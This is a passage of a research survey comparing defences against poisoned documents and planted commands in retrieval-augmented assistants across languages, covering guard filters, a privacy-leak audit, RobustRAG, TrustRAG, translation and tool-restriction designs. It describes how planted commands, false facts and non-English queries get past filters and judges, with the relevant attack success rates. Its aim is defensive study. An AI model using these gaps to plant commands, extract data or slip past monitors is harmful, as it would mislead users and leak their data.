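Most of this evidence concerns harmful requests from users. A planted command can be harmless, such as an instruction to recommend the canteen's soup, and a guard that looks for violence or hate speech isn't designed to flag it. A false closing time contains neither harmful content nor a command, so it gets past both kinds of filter in every language. Detection rates for Llama Guard or MrGuard are therefore weak evidence of how well they catch poisoned documents.

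Filters built to detect planted commands address the problem more directly, but there is less evidence on how they perform in different languages. *MIPIAD* (2026) presents a detector for commands hidden in documents, emails and web pages, and tests it in English and Bangla. Its developers designed it to extend to other languages but have not yet shown that it works in them.

*BrowseSafe++* contains 38,675 planted commands, most of them from real websites that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. In 24.4% of cases, the command and the page had no language in common, usually with an English command on a non-English page. A filter for these pages has to find English commands inside text in many other languages, which is a different task from understanding a harmful request in Swahili.

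The collection may miss some of the languages that matter most. Chen and colleagues found candidate pages with an existing filter and a set of text patterns, then had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash vote on which pages contained a command. These tools would be less likely to pick up commands in languages they handle badly, so a detector could score well on the collection and still miss those commands.

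Long documents can also trigger more false alarms in less common languages. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning each one. The same content often takes more tokens in less common languages, so a translation can have more segments than the original. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments in both languages, and its errors are independent, a four-segment English document has a 3.9% chance of a false alarm, while a ten-segment translation has a 9.6% chance.

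### An audit of each filtering stage

In their August 2026 privacy audit, Li and colleagues tested for data leaks rather than poisoning and reported separate figures for each filter. For each of the 100 English documents, the attacker knew a project name or case number and made three differently worded requests in each language for the invented personal detail in that document.

The output filter looked for email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identifiers. It stopped all of these from leaking in every language, because their format doesn't depend on the language of the answer. Names and addresses have no such format, so the comparison between languages rests on the 40 documents that contained one of those. The input judge, Qwen2.5-7B with English instructions and examples, decided whether to block each request before the system searched for documents. The table gives the results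 in percent:

| Query language | Documents leaked, output filter only | Queries the judge blocked | Documents leaked, both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.5 | 100 | 0 |
| German | 77.5 | 96.0 | 0 |
| Arabic | 75.0 | 96.3 | 7.5 |
| Chinese | 62.5 | 97.7 | 0 |
| Swahili | 42.5 | 76.7 | 17.5 |

With only the output filter, English queries leaked most because the rest of the system worked best in English. For queries in other languages, the right document was 16 to 29 percentage points less likely to be among the top five results, and the answer was 25 to 37 points less likely to contain the detail word for word. The judge reversed the order, blocking every English query but letting through nearly a quarter of the Swahili ones.

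The Swahili results also show why each factor in the four-stage product must be conditional on the one before. Multiplying the 42.5% leak rate by the share of Swahili queries that passed the judge (23.3%) predicts leaks from 9.9% of documents, but 17.5% leaked. Of the 17 documents that leaked without the judge, seven still leaked with it, partly because the attacker had three attempts at each.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the judge missed Swahili queries because it couldn't read them. If so, translating them back into English should have helped, but the share of Swahili queries blocked fell slightly, from 76.7% to 71.3%, and the Arabic share fell from 96.3% to 90.0%. Giving the judge instructions and examples in Swahili didn't help either (74.7% blocked).

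One explanation is that the original translation from English into Swahili had already removed the signs that someone was trying to extract personal data. The judge would then have received only a vague request, while the answering model also had the document and could still supply the detail. In a small follow-up test, the researchers took 17 of the Arabic and Swahili queries that still caused leaks when the judge had instructions in the user's language, and gave the judge the relevant document as well. It then blocked 15 of them, which fits this explanation.

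The back-translation test can't confirm the explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B translated in both directions and judged the result. If it handles Swahili badly, its translations back into English will be bad too. Other filters may have the same weakness, since Google Cloud's release notes mention a translation process for non-English requests. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), another system that translates before it screens, reports 94.3% detection and 2% false positives for Arabic in its hardest test. But the paper also reports over 96% detection in every combination of language and model, so its figures are hard to trust.

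Poor translation also limits the audit in other ways. Only 70% to 73% of the project names and case numbers survived translation unchanged, which made the right document harder to find. Between 43% and 67% of the direct requests in Chinese, German and Swahili came out as fragments of fewer than 30 characters. Fluent Swahili writers would probably have made clearer requests, which the judge might have recognised more easily, but which might also have extracted data more often when the judge missed them.

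The sample is also small. The Swahili leak rate with both filters comes from seven documents out of 40, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.5% to 30%. The Arabic rate comes from three documents. English, German and Chinese had no leaks, but the true leak rate for each could still be as high as about 6%.

The alternative judge, Mistral-7B, blocked almost everything, including the Swahili queries. Every query in the audit was an attack, so a filter that refused every request would have scored slightly higher, and the audit could not measure how many ordinary questions Mistral-7B would have blocked.

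## Which defences rely least on the language of the text?

Limits on what an agent may do rely least on language, because they apply however well the system reads a document. But they don't stop an agent from repeating a false claim. The main defences against false claims compare retrieved documents with one another, and the published tests of these defences use English collections. Translating every document before the model reads it relies most on language.

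### Translating the documents first

*Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task* (Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch, 2026) presents a translation method called CrossRAG. It searches Wikipedia in many languages, translates the five best passages into English, and has the model answer in the language of the question. The researchers designed it to improve answers, not security, and their tests include no planted documents.

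On three multilingual question sets, CrossRAG scored 2 to 4 points higher on average than the same search with untranslated passages. GPT-4o, Command-R and Llama-3-8B gained 3.7 to 5.0 points in low-resource languages and 2.5 to 3.4 in high-resource ones. (Command-R's figures don't fit together, since its overall gain of 2.2 points is smaller than its gain in either group.)

The paper's 2025 preprint, *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task*, compares several methods with Llama-3-8B. These are the percentages of correct answers on two of the question sets:

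| Method | MKQA | MLQA |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the question, search only English | 41.4 | 44.5 |
| Search all languages, leave passages as they are | 53.1 | 50.6 |
| CrossRAG with Google Translate | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| CrossRAG with GPT-4o as translator | 58.5 | 55.4 |
| Leave passages as they are, but first train Llama to translate | 58.9 | 54.7 |

Translating documents into English might help when they contradict each other. In *Where's Waldo?*, models strongly favoured the article in the language of the question, and no document has that advantage if all of them are in English. The preprint version also found that document order mattered less after translation. Neither version of the paper tests whether translation makes a model less likely to accept a false document.

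Translation could make planted commands more dangerous. A good translator will translate the command along with everything else, and GPT-OSS-20B, which largely ignored Swahili commands in the relevance study, often followed English ones. If the translator is itself a language model, it might also follow the command. Translation would at least let a filter trained mostly on English check the text in its best language, but translating before a safety decision has had modest results so far. It closed about half of the gap with English in MAPS and didn't help the judge in the privacy audit block Swahili queries.

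Translation can also damage legitimate text. Ranaldi and colleagues found that mistranslated questions led to the wrong passages and misleading answers. A mistranslated name or date in a document would reach the model as if it were the original.

### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called RobustRAG. By default, the model answers the question from each passage separately, so a planted passage can spoil only one answer. The system then combines the answers, taking a vote if the question is multiple-choice. One planted passage can add at most one vote to a false option, so the right option still wins if it leads by at least two votes among the other passages.

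Free-text answers are harder to count. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that appear in at least μ answers, where

μ = min(αn, β)

The number of passages that produced an answer is n. For short answers, the researchers set α to 0.2 and β to 3. With eight answers, μ is 1.6, so a keyword has to appear in at least two of them. The model then answers again using only the surviving keywords. For longer texts, another version adds up, across passages, the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word.

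This design lets the researchers prove, for some questions, that no single planted passage among ten could make the answer wrong. With Mistral-7B and the keyword method, they proved this for 38% of questions in a set about current news. Without an attack, the system answered 71% of the whole set correctly, compared with 69% with no defence. In tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, no attack succeeded more than 15% of the time with RobustRAG, while some succeeded more than 90% of the time without it.

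The proof holds whatever language the planted passage is in, because it allows that passage to contain anything. Language still affects how many questions the proof covers, because that depends on how many genuine passages lead to the same answer.

Xiang and colleagues point out that "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha", the mountain's Nepali name, are both correct answers to the same question. Counting keywords doesn't reveal that they match. This is a small problem if most sources use the same name, but in a mixed-language collection, six correct passages might produce six different names or spellings, each with a count of one. If two planted passages give the same false name, it will be the only one to survive. (The numbers are invented.)

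Telling the model to answer in English should reduce this problem, although the small models tested by Qi, Fernández and Bisazza often answered in the passage's language even when told not to. Translating the passages first, as CrossRAG does, might be more reliable. No published study has tested either remedy with RobustRAG.

RobustRAG also needs useful genuine passages to outnumber planted ones. With five planted passages out of ten, the researchers could no longer prove that the defence would hold. In a language with only one or two reliable pages on a topic, a couple of false pages might be enough to defeat it. Searching in other languages would add genuine evidence, and balanced retrieval would reserve places for it, but planted pages could take some of those places.

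### Removing documents that are too similar

RobustRAG treats agreement between documents as a sign of truth, while *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats very close similarity as a sign of an attack. Attacks such as PoisonedRAG produce several texts for the same question in the same way, so their embeddings lie close together.

TrustRAG first sorts the retrieved documents into two clusters and removes a cluster if its documents are suspiciously similar. It measures similarity using embeddings and ROUGE-L, a score for words that two texts share in the same order. In the second stage, the model generates an account of the topic from its training alone, compares this with the remaining documents, and discards those that conflict or seem manipulative.

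The table shows the percentage of questions for which Llama-3.1-8B gave the attacker's answer. The questions come from NQ, a standard English-language set, and the system retrieved five documents for each.

| Planted texts per question | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, first stage only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 27 | 50 | 9 |
| 2 | 93 | 46 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 97 | 63 | 3 | 1 |
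| 4 | 98 | 75 | 19 | 1 |
| 5 | 98 | 83 | 6 | 2 |

A single planted text has no close copies to cluster with, so the defence depends mostly on its second stage. RobustRAG gets steadily worse as the planted texts approach a majority.

The full version of TrustRAG took about twice as long as an undefended system. In the same tests, RobustRAG took 11 to 12 times as long, although Xiang and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.2 to 3.7 times in their own setup.

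Both of TrustRAG's similarity checks could behave differently in a mixed-language collection. Kim and colleagues found that some multilingual embeddings place texts in the same language too close together, so the two clusters might separate English documents from Arabic ones instead of planted documents from genuine ones. The word-overlap check also depends on language, because a passage and its translation share almost no words. Three genuine Maltese pages based on the same press release could overlap enough to look like an attack.

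These are predictions, since Zhou and colleagues used only English question sets. Even in English, clustering defences are sensitive to technical choices. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested another such defence with three clustering methods and six models, and the average attack success rate ranged from 6% with the best method to 44% with the worst. A newer defence, *PRA-RAG* (2026), which combines information from several small samples of the retrieved texts, was also tested in English, on the same three question sets as *TrustRAG*.

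TrustRAG's second stage depends on language in another way, because it uses the model's own knowledge. *EcoSafeRAG* (2025) criticises this stage and RobustRAG's keyword method for relying on what the model already knows, when retrieval is meant to supply what it doesn't. The objection is stronger in languages where models know less, as GPT-4o-mini did in Bengali in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

### An independent comparison of seven defences

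The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences against 13 attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as the default answering model. These are some of the results on NQ, in percent:

| Defence | False facts: attack success | False facts: correct answers | Planted commands: attack success | Planted commands: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 27 | 94 | 2 |
| Perplexity filter | 60 | 27 | 94 | 3 |
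| RobustRAG | 31 | 43 | 28 | 39 |
| TrustRAG | 5 | 68 | 3 | 72 |

The perplexity filter removes text that a language model predicts poorly. It barely helped, because fluent planted text is easy to predict. In a low-resource language, it could also remove a lot of harmless text, since a model with little training in that language may predict even ordinary text poorly.

Judging by the retrieval scores, planted texts filled nearly all five places. This is far outside the conditions RobustRAG was built for, so the benchmark is a harsh test of it. Most of TrustRAG's correct answers must therefore have come from GPT-4o-mini's training, which would help less with a question about local news in Bengali.

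TrustRAG also made the system less accurate. On most of the benchmark's datasets, accuracy with TrustRAG was more than 20 points below accuracy without any attack or defence, which was 82% on NQ. Its logs record that it often removed every retrieved text, even when all were genuine. Zhou and colleagues had found a milder version of this problem. With one embedding model and no planted texts, their first stage discarded 12% of genuine documents on NQ and 33% on MS-MARCO, another English set.

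When Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts per question to the NQ collection, the system gave fewer correct answers with TrustRAG than without it under 10 of the 13 attacks. This kind of filter may therefore be most useful where correct texts are scarce, as in many smaller languages. But in those languages, the model's memory is also least likely to make up for the documents the filter removes.

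### Controlling who can add documents

A company can protect its collection without analysing any text if it allows only certain staff to add or edit documents. It can also record who added each document and when, so it can quickly remove everything from a compromised account. Both measures protect a Swahili page as well as an English one if the same rules apply to both. They don't help if an authorised person copies in a false page from elsewhere.

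The storage system should create these records itself, because an attacker may control the information on a page. Xiang and colleagues, for example, do not treat search rank or timestamps as reliable evidence, since attackers can manipulate both.

On the open web, a system can restrict its searches to approved sites or block known bad ones. Lists of approved sites are safer but could leave very few sources in a small language, especially if the people who compile them can't read it. Blocklists go out of date, as ChatGPT's links to newer Pravda addresses showed.

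### Limiting what an agent can do

A model can also use a document's origin to decide which instructions to follow. The prompt-hardening rules that Pulipaka and colleagues tested work this way, and they stopped English commands about equally well regardless of the document's language. But such rules work only if the model follows them.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. At a minimum, the surrounding software has to block tools that could leak private data or make damaging changes. For instance, an agent that has read a web page might still be able to summarise it but not send an email. Saving a note to memory should also count as an action with harmful side effects.

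This protection doesn't depend on recognising the command, so it should work equally well in Irish, Arabic or English. However, it limits what the agent can do for its user. For example, the agent couldn't read a supplier's email and then pay the invoice, because the rule forbids that combination.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a more flexible system called FIDES. Information-flow control attaches labels such as "untrusted" to data, and software carries each label over to anything derived from that data. In the simplest version of FIDES, the model that plans the agent's steps never reads the retrieved text, so a command inside a document can't change the plan. The model can still pass a document to a tool by referring to it by a name, such as "file 1".

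This is enough for a request such as "send this file to Ana", but not for "do the tasks listed in this file", where the next step depends on the file's contents. A model then has to read the untrusted text, so its language skills matter again. The researchers measured how often users' tasks succeeded as well as how often attacks did, because an agent that did nothing would be perfectly secure. They used AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks in English, so the results don't show how much usefulness the system would lose in other languages.

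Another option is to ask the user before any important action. The user's language then matters more than the document's, because the user has to understand what they are approving. If an agent switches to English, as some did in *BABELARENA*, some users won't understand its request for approval. The software should generate the request and show the actual recipient or amount, since a hijacked model could write a misleading summary.

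### Why false facts still get through

These limits stop an assistant from carrying out orders planted in a document, but they don't stop it from repeating false facts. If a planted wiki page says the library closes at three instead of six, an assistant that repeats this is using the page as its user intended and hasn't called a forbidden tool. Software can label the answer as coming from an unverified page, which may make the user more careful, but the label doesn't show whether the closing time is right.

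A false fact can also change an action that the user did request. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to book a desk for the last hour before closing. The assistant is allowed to book desks, and it follows the employee's instructions, but it books from two to three instead of five to six. If it asks for approval first, the employee will see the times, but will have a reason to cancel only if they already know when the library closes.
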